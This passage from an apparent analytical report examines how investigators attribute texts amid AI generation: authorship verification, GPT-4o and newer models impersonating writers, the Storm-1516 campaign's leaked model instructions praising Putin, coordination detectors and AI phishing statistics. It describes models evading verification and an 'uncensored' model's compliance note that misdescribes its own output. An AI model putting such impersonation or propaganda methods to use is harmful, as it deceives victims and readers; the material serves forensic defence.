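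The software first replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels, so "I really enjoyed your book" becomes "I ADVERB VERB your NOUN". This makes it less likely that two texts will match just because they share a topic. From the candidate's known texts, the software then builds a grammar model, which gives the probability of each word, label or punctuation mark after the ones before it in the sentence. It builds 100 reference models in the same way, each from a random sample of other people's sentences as large as the candidate's. Finally, it scores the disputed text:

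λ = sum over all tokens of the average of log [p(token | candidate's model) ÷ p(token | reference model)]

The average is over the 100 reference models. Suppose the candidate rarely puts an adverb after "I", so the candidate's model gives ADVERB a probability of 5% and every reference model gives it 10%. That token adds log 0.5, or −0.69. If the candidate's model then gives "your" 12% and the others give it 3%, that token adds log 4, or 1.39. If the other tokens are equally probable under all the models, λ is about 0.69, which means the sentence is about twice as probable under the candidate's model as under the reference models.

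An examiner can break the score λ down by sentence and token to show which writing habits produced it. The score still needs calibration before it can serve as a likelihood ratio. On Enron emails, calibration reduced the Cllr from 3.6, which is worse than having no evidence, to 0.43.

In 96 test cases from the Enron emails, LambdaG correctly matched 42 of the 48 same-author cases and wrongly matched 3 of the 48 different-author cases. A match was therefore 14 times as likely when the author was the same (87.5% ÷ 6.25%), which is its likelihood ratio. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong matches could be as high as about 17%, which would reduce the ratio to about 5. LambdaG was the most accurate method on eleven of the twelve English-language collections that Nini and colleagues tested. These figures come from the 2024 version of their work, which preceded the journal article *Grammar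 as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2026).

### Four explanations for one email

Suppose that an email ordering a large payment comes from a finance director's account, and she denies sending it. An examiner now has at least four explanations to consider:

| Explanation | Likely result of comparison with her known emails | Records that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| She wrote it | Match | Drafts and edit history on her computer |
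| Someone else wrote it | No match | A login from another person's device |
| A model wrote it for her | No match | A prompt in her chat history |
| A model imitated her for someone else | Usually no match | A prompt in the impostor's chat history, copies of her old emails |

At the Enron error rates, the probability of a "no match" result is 94% if another person wrote the email and 12.5% if she did, a ratio of 7.5. If the method also fails to match 90% of emails that a model drafts for her, "no match" is only 1.04 times as likely when another person wrote the email as when a model drafted it for her. The result is fair evidence that she didn't write the email herself, but very little evidence about whether she ordered the payment.

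If the director and an impostor gave the same model the same prompt and sample emails, style could not help separate the last two explanations. Both would be equally likely to get any given text, so the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, however good the method.

Mikros recommends treating a model's involvement as a competing hypothesis, reporting the uncertainty, and validating the method on texts of the same genre. LambdaG's results show why genre matters. On news articles, it recognised 65% of same-author cases and wrongly matched 24% of the others, so a match had a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. On chat logs, its accuracy was 95.5% when the reference texts were also chat logs, and about 27 percentage points lower when they were academic papers.

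For the director's email, the test material should be business emails that cover all four explanations: emails she wrote, emails her colleagues wrote, emails a model drafted at her request, and emails in which a model imitated her.

### Can GPT-4o impersonate a particular person?

Zeng and Nini tested the fourth explanation on three kinds of text that often turn up in investigations: Enron emails by 76 writers, text and chat messages by 46, and British tweets from 2014 by 60. For each genre, they chose one text by a writer who was not a target and had GPT-4o rewrite it in each target's style, with samples of that person's writing in the prompt, so all the imitations in a genre had the same content.

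They used four kinds of prompt. One was a one-sentence instruction of the kind a novice might type. In another, GPT-4o first wrote its own detailed instructions for imitating the target. A third assigned it the role of a specialist in mimicry and listed features to watch, such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings. With the most elaborate prompt, it proposed three plans, voted for the best, wrote five drafts and voted for the best of those.

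Zeng and Nini then used six verification methods to compare each imitation with the target's real writing. Three of them, LambdaG, *n-gram tracing* and the *ranking-based impostors method*, do not use neural networks. N-gram tracing looks for short strings of characters that the texts share, and the impostors method checks whether the disputed text is consistently closer to the candidate's writing than to similar texts by others. The other three, AdHominem, LUAR and STAR, are neural networks trained to place texts by the same author close together. Every score was calibrated as a log-likelihood ratio, so a positive value was evidence that the target wrote the text and a negative value was evidence that somebody else did.

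The vast majority of the values were negative. STAR rejected the imitations most strongly, while AdHominem's scores clustered near zero and were inconclusive. Confidence was highest for tweets and lowest for emails. No kind of prompt worked consistently better than the others, so elaborate planning and voting gave the impostor no reliable advantage.

LambdaG and the impostors method rejected imitations slightly less often than genuine texts by other people, whereas STAR and LUAR rejected imitations more often. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations, in relative terms. But LUAR was poor at rejecting genuine emails by other people. It can have rejected at most 59% of them (1 ÷ 1.69), because a rejection rate cannot exceed 100%.

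Zeng and Nini think GPT-4o's imitations were detectable because their vocabulary was too varied. People repeat their favourite phrases, and the imitations contained less repetition than the targets' own writing. STAR and LUAR may therefore have been detecting machine text as well as comparing authors. If so, they might also reject an email that the candidate wrote and then had a model polish.

The experiment covers an impostor with little skill who prompts one 2024 model in English at its default settings. Zeng and Nini didn't test an attacker who runs a verification method on each draft and keeps revising. They also didn't have people judge the imitations, and one that fails every statistical test may still convince a hurried colleague.

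### Newer models and fine-tuning

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) repeated the attempt with six models available in January 2026. Each model received three Amazon reviews by the same person, about 2,100 words in all, and had to write a review of a different kind of product. The targets were 100 reviewers with unusually consistent styles. An imitation succeeded if its LUAR distance from the real reviews was below the threshold that best separated same-author from different-author pairs.

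Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. If a method that accepts 87.5% of a person's real texts also accepted 32.5% of the imitations, a match would be only about 2.7 times as likely for a real text as for an imitation.

Much of Gemini's success came from copying. When Gupta and Ishihara compared two sets of reviews by the same people, they found 58 identical sentences. Gemini's imitations shared 743 sentences with the reviews in its prompts, and 690 even when the prompt forbade copying. An examiner can search for such copies only in old texts that are available. If the impostor worked from private emails that nobody else has kept, the copied sentences will look like the imitated writer's own habits.

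Consistent writers were easier to imitate, and the effect was statistically clear for five of the six models. A distinctive style made no reliable difference. Success rates would therefore probably be lower for ordinary reviewers than for these 100.

Genre may also affect how well models imitate a person's style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of more than 400 everyday writers, reports that models came closer to a person's style in news and email than in blogs and forums. This fits Zeng and Nini's finding that verification results were least confident for emails, and it makes payment fraud harder to investigate, since that fraud is often carried out by email.

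None of these studies tested a model that an impostor had fine-tuned on one person's writing. Mikros cites research suggesting that fine-tuning on a small collection of texts can produce a convincing imitation. The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors writing styles using just two books* describes a study comparing prompting with fine-tuning, in which 159 people judged passages in the style of well-known writers. Text that convinces readers might not fool LambdaG, and few private individuals have published two books, though a stolen mailbox might contain as much text. Gupta and Ishihara also cite an experiment in which more strategic attacks with open models fooled a verification system up to 78% of the time. Zeng and Nini's negative result is therefore good evidence about casual impostors but not determined ones.

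### What editing does to a personal style

Mixed text is probably more common than deliberate imitation, and it complicates both detection and verification. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three open-weight models edit 1,000 human texts in 31 ways, from correcting grammar to restructuring. Fully generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and spread its word use more evenly. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and the word use less even. Its biggest effect was to lower the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs.

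A classifier using 14 measures of style separated model-edited text from generated text with an AUROC of 0.98, but from human text with only 0.80. EditLens, a neural detector designed to measure how much a model has edited a text, was better at separating edited text from human text (0.97) than from generated text (0.85). It caught 91% of edited texts at a false positive rate of 5%, so a flag gives a likelihood ratio of about 18 in favor of editing. Light edits were harder to detect than heavy ones.

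A text edited by a model may keep much or little of the writer's idiolect. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) measured how much editing removes one kind of trace, the influence of a writer's first language. Correcting grammar left many unusual word choices and phrasings, so identification of the first language remained fairly accurate. With heavier editing and paraphrasing, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 28.7%. In the earlier case of the Polish supplier, an email with no trace of Polish could still come from the usual clerk if the clerk had a model rephrase it.

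People also edit drafts that a model wrote. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 participants to revise model drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like their own work. The revisions moved each draft towards its editor's style, but the results were still closer to the model's writing and to other people's edited drafts than to the editor's unassisted writing.

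An examiner who compares two edited drafts may therefore link two strangers because they used the same model. The examiner can make the same mistake with the finance director if her "known" emails are recent ones she drafted with a chatbot. As with a detector's comparison texts, older emails are safer. Her own opinion of the disputed email is less useful than it seems, because Baumler and colleagues' participants thought their edited drafts represented their style just as well as their unassisted texts did.

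Knowing which passages the person wrote and which the model wrote would help, but current tools are weak at separating them. Mikros cites a study of texts that people and models wrote together, in which detectors did poorly when passages were short, the writer changed often, or a person had revised the model's sentences. In other research, general-purpose language models found changes of style between sentences more accurately than older methods. However, a change of topic can look like a change of writer. A paragraph of bank details, for example, will differ from a friendly greeting even if the same writer produced both. Mikros recommends reporting the degree of AI involvement with a margin of error instead of labelling a text "AI" or "human". That margin will usually be wide, given how badly the systems at PAN 2025 sorted mixed texts.

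### Drafts, devices and accounts

Writing style more often leads investigators to the decisive evidence than serves as that evidence. In the Unabomber case, comparing language helped the FBI get a warrant to search Kaczynski's cabin, where agents found bomb components and journals describing the crimes.

For the finance director's email, the equivalent might be the document's edit history. Text that grew over forty minutes, with false starts and corrections, suggests that somebody composed it at the keyboard. If the text appeared all at once, it was probably pasted, but the source could be a chatbot, her own notes or a colleague's draft. Investigators should examine the original file or account, because copying the words into a new document doesn't copy the edit history.

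A chat log can show whether the director had a model write the payment order or an impostor had it imitate her, which the style of the text cannot. A prompt in her account asking for a polite payment order supports the first explanation. If the prompt is in someone else's account, includes her old emails and asks for an imitation, it suggests an impostor. The provider may still have a copy of the log if it is missing from the device.

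Account and device records can also mislead, because they do not show who was typing. Zeng and Nini describe several murders in which the killer sent messages from the victim's phone. In one case, Christopher Birks killed his wife Amanda and then used her phone to text himself and some of her friends. Phone records would have correctly traced those messages to her phone, but not to the killer. Investigators therefore also need evidence of who had the device at the time, such as its location, a fingerprint unlock, camera footage or a witness.

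Several records that agree are much harder to explain away than any one of them. Suppose the director's chat log contains the draft at 14:02, the edit history shows it appearing in the email at 14:03, and a colleague saw her at her desk. An impostor would have needed to use her unlocked computer while she was sitting at it. If the colleague saw her assistant at the computer instead, the assistant may have been committing fraud or following her instructions. Investigators would then need to look for a call or message in which she asked for the payment.

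## Examining the texts of an influence campaign

An examiner studying an influence campaign has thousands of texts instead of one email, but usually no candidate author to compare them with. The volume helps, because a slip that operators make in one article out of ten will turn up hundreds of times. It also makes it easy to measure how the articles differ from ordinary journalism, but some of those differences exist only because the articles are propaganda, whether or not an LLM wrote them.

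Icard, Vuichard and colleagues faced this problem in *Propaganda Forensics* (August 2026) when they studied Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads invented stories about Ukraine and its Western supporters. The operation publishes much of its material on CopyCop, a network of websites posing as news outlets. The study covers 2,646 French articles from 84 of those sites, dated between December 2024 and December 2025. The sites were going offline, so the researchers collected whatever they could still reach. For comparison, the French press group Ouest-France supplied 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the same twelve months. The researchers treat these as human-written, although some journalists were already using language models by then.

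### Instructions left in the articles

Models sometimes add a remark about the task to the text they produce, and a careless operator publishes both. Icard and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.6, search every article for such leaks. It flagged 238 articles, or 9%, on 50 of the 84 sites, and gave each one a single label:

| Kind of leak | Articles | Example | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
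| Comment on the task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention Macron | Hard to think of one |
| Claimed identity | 81, mainly on one site | "expert with over 30 years of experience" | A person could write this |
| Stray English | 42 | "But may be que" | Bad machine translation, or text added by the website's software |

The comments on the task are much better evidence than the stray English. One of the English examples, an invitation to subscribe and get new posts by email, looks like standard wording from a newsletter form. Icard and colleagues did not check the model's labels against human judgements, so they describe the counts as approximate. An examiner preparing a case should read all 238 passages.

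The most informative leak opens an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It lists ten instructions in English, with the model's note on how it had carried out each one. The instructions were to extract a source article, rewrite it in French, change the wording but keep the substance, avoid mentioning other media, condemn French president Emmanuel Macron, condemn Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky, condemn Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems if the source mentioned them, speak well of Vladimir Putin, and leave out people the source did not mention.

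Evidence of generation is rarely this direct. A person has no reason to open a French news article with a compliance report in English, and anyone faking such slips on 50 sites would need control of all of them. The list is also good evidence of the text's purpose, which no detector score could have shown. The operator wanted praise for Putin in an article about Maxwell, and so was not trying to report the news.

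The list is an unreliable description of the article. The model's note on Macron lists a direct condemnation of him as an addition and quotes the words "We firmly oppose". In the article, those words introduce a rejection of conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears. The list is therefore evidence of what the operators asked for, in the model's wording, but an examiner has to read the article to find out what the model wrote.

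The other 91% of articles contain no leak, but this is almost no evidence that a human wrote any given one, because about the same share would lack a leak even if models had written the whole collection. The evidence that models wrote these articles too is their appearance in the same network and signs that the operators reused their instructions. The note about an original that did not mention Macron is one such sign, since it makes sense only if the operators had asked for something about him. Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators systematically applied a fixed set of instructions. That is plausible, but the full list of instructions comes from one article, and the researchers do not say how many of the 115 comments match items on it.

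### Missing quotations and repeated sentences

If the operators did reuse the instructions, the effects should appear across the whole collection. An instruction to avoid mentioning other media should reduce quotation. On average, 11% of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in a press article. Icard and colleagues also measured *objectivity*, which is roughly the share of factual markers, such as names, dates and amounts, among the factual and subjective markers in a text. It averaged 0.55 for CopyCop and 0.74 for the press, and CopyCop scored lower on 19 of 20 topics. CopyCop's articles were also more negative and, by one measure, grew more negative towards the end.

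These results fit the leaked list, but without the leaks they would be weak evidence that a model wrote the articles. As Icard and colleagues acknowledge, the two collections differ in authorship, purpose and outlet. A human propagandist with the same instructions would probably quote few people too. The researchers cite earlier work on a different set of propaganda articles, which the French authorities had identified in 2023. Annotators found adequate sources in 35% of those articles and in 80% of mainstream ones, so thin sourcing may be typical of propaganda whether people or models write it. To separate the causes, researchers would also need propaganda written by people and neutral news written by models.

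Nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. This is good evidence that the operators recycled material, but weak evidence that a model wrote it, because anyone can copy a paragraph between sites, and a model that rewrites the same article twice will usually word it differently each time. Icard and colleagues link the overlap to the instruction to change the wording, but that instruction should, if anything, have reduced the overlap.

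### Rewriting the articles with seven models

To test which model had written the articles, Icard and colleagues used RAIDAR, which measures how much of a text stays the same when a model rewrites it. Seven fairly small open-weight models each rewrote every article in both collections seven times. Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, had suspected three of these models in its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025): Meta's Llama 3.1 and two "uncensored" variants, Dolphin and Lexi, which developers had altered to not refuse requests. If one of these three had written the CopyCop articles, it should have changed them less than it changed the press articles.

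| Rewriting model | Suspected beforehand | Changed CopyCop articles less than press articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Dolphin and Lexi | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes, with the largest difference |
| Zephyr, built on Mistral | No | Yes |
| Qwen2 | No | No clear difference |
| Gemma 2 | No | No, it changed them more |

All three suspected models behaved as predicted, but so did two others. Icard and colleagues conclude that the test supports the Llama 3 attribution and may also point to Mistral's family. A simpler explanation is that several models make few or no changes to generated text, whichever model wrote it.

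Gemma's result is harder to explain. If Gemma had only failed to recognise another model's writing, it should have changed both collections about equally. It changed the CopyCop articles more, so something besides authorship probably affects the scores. The press articles, for instance, contain more quotations and are longer, with a median of 18 sentences against 14 for the CopyCop articles.

The effect is also small. Averaged over the seven models, the difference between the collections accounts for about 2% of the variation in articles' scores (a partial eta squared of .022). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random CopyCop article would be better preserved after rewriting than a random press article about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With 5,000 articles, such a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to judge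 a single article by. Some models showed a wider gap than the average, but Icard and colleagues give no error rates for classifying articles with any of the models.

A control set of texts from known models would have helped a great deal. The researchers could have taken 300 press articles, had each of the seven models rewrite them under the leaked instructions, and run the same test on the 2,100 results. If Mistral changed every model's output less than it changed the press articles, its result for CopyCop would be no evidence of the source. If each model changed its own output least, the test could tell the models apart, and the Mistral result would deserve attention. The main test took about 670 hours on high-end processors, and at that rate the control test would have added about 280. It would still have covered only the public versions of seven models, and the operators may have fine-tuned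 theirs.

### How other investigators reached their conclusions

Recorded Future attributed CopyCop's text to the Llama 3 family without analysing style. In February 2025, an article on one of CopyCop's American sites contained leaked model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. The closest match Recorded Future found was a Llama model with a cutoff of March 2023, though it acknowledges that models can report this date inexactly.

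The better evidence came from John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Moscow and, according to several investigations, runs the sites. At a round table there in January 2025, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama and said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train models on. In a television interview, he showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. Ollama runs many families of models, including Mistral's, so the script is evidence only that the operators did not depend on a hosted service.

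Recorded Future chose Dolphin and Lexi because they were the two most popular uncensored versions of the model. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on what other people download. The rewriting test cannot confirm it, because the test gave the same result for models outside the Llama family. The Llama family is a fairly well-supported lead, but the particular version is unknown.

French investigators were more cautious. A May 2025 report on Storm-1516 by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, describes the sites as consisting mainly of press articles that AI tools had reworded. It does not name a model. VIGINUM connected at least 293 sites to the network through similarities in how the operators had registered, configured and used them, so the links do not depend on whether AI or people wrote the articles.

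The evidence about who paid for the network also came from outside the texts, since no analysis of style could have traced the money. Recorded Future cites *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury for the claim that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, financed Dougan's servers for running models. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* cites a similar finding by Bloomberg, based on research by Ukrainian intelligence, and reports that the EU sanctioned Dougan in December 2025. Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in the matter, so the American sources are useful support.

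### Finding accounts that act together

An investigator can also check whether the accounts spreading a story are working together, whoever wrote the posts. Coordination detection means looking for accounts that behave more alike than independent ones would, by posting at the same moments, sharing the same links or repeating the same story. In a simple example from Recorded Future, two influencers shared articles from a related Russian operation with identical wording, within 20 minutes of each other, before Moldova's 2025 election. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* describes a larger set of accounts that systematically spread Storm-1516's articles about that election. Some were fan accounts for political figures such as Ivanka Trump.

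Operators with a language model can easily avoid identical wording. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how this affects coordination detectors. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Israel and Iran. They then inserted invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign. Every campaign channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed the campaign's story.

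Most of the detectors count matching posts and adjust for how much each channel publishes:

tie between two channels = matching pairs of posts ÷ √(posts by one × posts by the other)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. If two campaign channels publish 196 posts each in a fortnight and 40 pairs match, their tie is 40 ÷ 196, or 0.20. Two big news channels with 2,000 posts each and 100 matching pairs have a tie of only 0.05. If the matches were not divided by the number of posts, the news channels would look more suspicious because they often cover the same events. This happened in the researchers' first tests.

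The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating campaign channels from real ones.

| What the detector compares | Campaign that suits it | Campaign that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords the story |
| Links | 1.00 | No use when posts carry no links |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 when channels post hours apart |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 | 0.74–0.80 when the story has no distinctive names |
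| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 with one vague campaign post a day |

Comparing meaning worked best. The detector uses embeddings that place English and Russian sentences with the same meaning close together, so it also found campaigns in which half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian.

For the quiet campaigns, at most one of the ten highest-scoring channels was a campaign channel, despite the figures of 0.87 to 0.94. For the harder of the two quiet campaigns, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. With ten campaign channels and 195 real ones, that means eight correct flags and about 32 wrong ones, a precision of 20%.

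The apparent false positives were also spread unevenly across political groups. In the same test, the detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector that compared wording had a different bias and flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war. Channels that relay the same news agencies or official statements resemble one another, so a platform that removed every flagged channel would silence some political communities much more than others. Some of the flags may have been correct, because Antonakaki and Ioannidis knew which channels they had inserted but could not know whether any of the real ones were coordinating.

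### Scoring channels without a known campaign

A coordination score is much harder to interpret when nobody knows which accounts belong to a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, scored six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities, using about 353,000 posts and comments. They combined four measures, each scaled from 0 to 1 within an event such as the war in Ukraine:

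score = (similarity of meaning + burstiness + shared phrases − variety of vocabulary) ÷ 4

*Burstiness* is high when a source posts in sudden spurts instead of at a steady pace. For the war in Ukraine, the pro-Russian channel IntelSlava scored highest, at 0.45. The channel wartranslated, which translates material from the front line and is broadly pro-Ukrainian, scored 0.41 for the war and had the highest score, 0.63, for the negotiations between the Trump administration, Ukraine and Russia. Rybar, a pro-Russian military channel, scored only 0.04 for the war, largely because it writes in Russian and shares almost no phrases with channels that write in English.

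These scores are weak evidence of coordination. Three of the four measures describe a single source, and only the count of shared phrases compares it with others. One of the most widely shared phrases was "president donald trump", which any channel covering the news would use. The scaling also guarantees that some source gets the maximum on each measure, even if none are working together. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had no confirmed campaigns to test the score against, and they say it cannot prove that a model wrote anything. A high score is best treated as a reason to look for a shared operator.

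### What a simulated platform cannot show

Because confirmed campaigns are scarce, some researchers simulate the whole platform. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built an artificial Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts for simulated versions of 100 real channels. The detectors failed there. On a reworded campaign, the detector that compares meaning had an AUROC of 1.00 among real channels and about 0.6 in the simulation. This was partly because the campaign's channels published more cover posts in the simulation, but the bigger problem seems to have been that the simulated channels' posts were all alike. Their typical coordination score was about 40 times that of the real channels, even though none of them belonged to a campaign.

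A detector's error rate in a simulation may therefore be far from its error rate on a real platform. The simulated channels also didn't react to events as the real ones did. On the first day of the Israel–Iran war, messages about the conflict rose more than tenfold on the real channels but only about twofold on the simulated ones.

Simulation is better suited to studying what models could do. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten model-run accounts promoting a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 others. When the ten were given only their common goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. The figure rose to 96% when they were also told who their teammates were, even without instructions on tactics. An operator may therefore not need to script every re-share. Unlike a real campaign, however, the simulated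 accounts had no reason to hide their cooperation.

The experiment cannot show whether such a campaign persuades people, because the 40 ordinary accounts were also models and their use of the hashtag is little evidence of how human voters would behave. A finding in *TeleTwin* has the same limit. Some simulated channels repeated a campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign. Real people who believe a false story could be flagged in the same way, but the simulation cannot show how often this would happen.

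### Reach, persuasion and where to spend effort

Most of CopyCop's generated articles seem to have had few readers. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) notes that the network's generated content had limited amplification on social media. According to the company's 2025 report, only six of 35 new sites aimed at Americans had carried the operators' own stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 only republished reworded news, which Recorded Future thinks is meant to make the sites look like real outlets.

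The invented stories did much better. VIGINUM examined 77 operations and found that their stories regularly drew millions of views on X. A video falsely accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president in 2024, of sexual assault got more than five million views in under 24 hours. VIGINUM estimates that more than half of the operations used recruited people, probably amateur actors, to appear on camera or record a voice-over. Text detectors are of little use against such videos.

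Many of the accounts and outlets that spread the stories were probably paid. The owner of one X account admitted receiving $100 for posting a video, and the news site *The South African* acknowledged being paid about €620 for an article. In such cases, a payment record is better evidence of an influence operation than proof that a model wrote the post.

Operators sometimes used models for the invented stories as well. In June 2025 a CopyCop site published a supposed exclusive about a huge planned Russian attack on Ukraine. The article ended with a model-generated remark describing the text as a rewrite. Other Russian networks still spread the story. A reader who noticed the remark could have discredited the article within minutes, without a detector.

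None of these figures measures persuasion. A view may last a second, and some viewers already agree with what they see. VIGINUM notes that members of the US Congress repeated some of the stories, including one in which Zelensky bought two yachts for $75 million, but those politicians may already have opposed aid to Ukraine. In the Grover experiment, readers rated propaganda as slightly more trustworthy after a model had rewritten it, but a higher rating is not a change of opinion. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show a story to randomly chosen people and compare their views with those of a similar group who had not seen it.

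An investigator with limited time should therefore concentrate on the invented stories and the accounts that spread them. Searching the articles for leaked instructions is also worthwhile, because it takes little effort and a clear leak is stronger evidence than a detector score. Classifying thousands of filler articles one by one would add little, and the time may be better spent on domain registrations. Recorded Future found that the operators register sites in batches and often leave them dormant until they need them, so an investigator who finds one early may be able to warn platforms before it carries a story. Investigators should also save copies of the pages straight away, because every site in Icard and colleagues' collection has since shut down.

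## Using text detection against phishing and scams

An investigator can spend months on a propaganda network, but a mail filter has seconds to decide whether to deliver a message. The filter can check whether the message is malicious or whether a model wrote it, but the results may differ because a real supplier may use a chatbot to draft an invoice and a fraudster may type a request for gift cards by hand.

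### Authorship as a sign of malice

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company receives 10,000 emails, of which 1% are malicious. Models wrote half of the malicious emails and a fifth of the legitimate ones:

| | A model wrote it | A person wrote it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |

A perfect detector of generated text would flag 2,030 emails, of which 50 would be malicious. Learning that a model wrote an email therefore raises the probability that it is malicious from 1% to only about 2.5%. If the company blocked all generated mail, it would stop half of the attacks but lose 1,980 legitimate messages.

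Better detectors can't make text detection much more useful against phishing, because the limit depends on who uses models. If models write 50% of phishing emails and 20% of legitimate ones, a perfect detector would flag a phishing email 2.5 times as often as a legitimate one. A detector that caught 90% of generated emails and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would already reach a ratio of 2.4.

### How much malicious email models write

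The best evidence on prevalence is a study that Wei Hao and colleagues presented at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. It produced the estimates cited earlier, that models wrote 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise in April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains how the team from Columbia, Chicago and Barracuda made these estimates.

The researchers had hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025, but no record of which ones a model had written. They assumed that people wrote every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they counted any flag on those emails as a false positive. This let them measure the false positive rate on real spam and fraud instead of on essays or news. They also tested their detectors on emails they had generated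 themselves. They then ran three detectors on the whole collection and based their main estimates on the most precise one, which makes the estimates conservative.

All three detectors showed a steady rise in generated text after ChatGPT's release, much faster for spam than for business email compromise. A spammer sends huge numbers of messages and benefits from rewording them, whereas someone impersonating a chief executive may need only a few convincing sentences. The detectors could also be exaggerating the gap, because they miss more generated text in short messages.

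The generated emails were more formal than the human ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but they did not differ significantly in urgency. Some of the spam consisted of reworded versions of one message. In an interview with Wang (2025) for *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Hao concludes that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies, and adds that this makes spam harder to detect. That is plausible, but the data include only emails that Barracuda caught, so they can't show how many generated ones got past it. Most of the recipients were also in countries where English is widely spoken, and the figures are now twenty months old.

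### Three figures and their sources

Some more dramatic figures circulate widely, and three of them appear in the introduction to a review by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). The review covers 56 studies of generated phishing, and its authors have since updated it.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company KnowBe4 that 82.6% of analysed phishing emails showed signs of AI use, but they give no detection method or error rate. "Signs of AI use" is also a looser criterion than AI authorship, since it could include an email that a person wrote and a model translated. Without a false positive rate, the figure is not a usable estimate of the share of phishing emails that models write.

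The review also reports that AI-enabled phishing gets click rates of up to 54%, compared with 12% for traditional campaigns. It cites Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), which says "we are seeing" this in phishing operations but does not explain how the rates were measured. Microsoft calls the difference a 450% increase, but 54% is 4.5 times 12%, which is a 350% increase. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2025 gave the same two rates and claimed that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

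*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is very probably the source of these numbers, since they all match its experiment. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient. The researchers divided 101 volunteers into four groups and counted how many clicked a link. The click rate was 12% for generic emails adapted from existing spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by a model, and 56% for a model's emails with human corrections. The experts did as well as the model, so the gap between 12% and 54% is evidence that careful targeting works, whoever writes the email.

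Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54% could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The volunteers came from universities, had signed up for what they thought was a study of marketing emails, and had told the researchers their affiliation and field. The experts' result is also shaky because a formatting error expanded the link in 11 of their 24 emails, and 72% of the people who got those clicked. The other 13 emails got about 5 clicks, or 38%.

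Phishing involving LLMs caused more than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025, according to Chen and colleagues, who cite the FBI's annual report on internet crime. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the FBI's AI figures count complaints that mentioned AI. These 22,364 complaints involved losses of $893 million, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of that to investment scams. The $10.3 million is presumably the share for phishing.

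Complaints are evidence of what victims believed, and few victims can know whether a model wrote the email that fooled them. Those who mention AI may mean a cloned voice or a fake video, so the data don't support a label as specific as "phishing involving LLMs". The FBI's AI totals could be too high or too low, though iTnews reports that the FBI thinks they may be too low. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) puts losses from all phishing and spoofing at $215 million in 2025, so the AI share would be about 5%. Complaints in this category fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025. Many victims never complain, but the spread of language models has not produced a visible surge in complaints.

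### How people respond to generated emails

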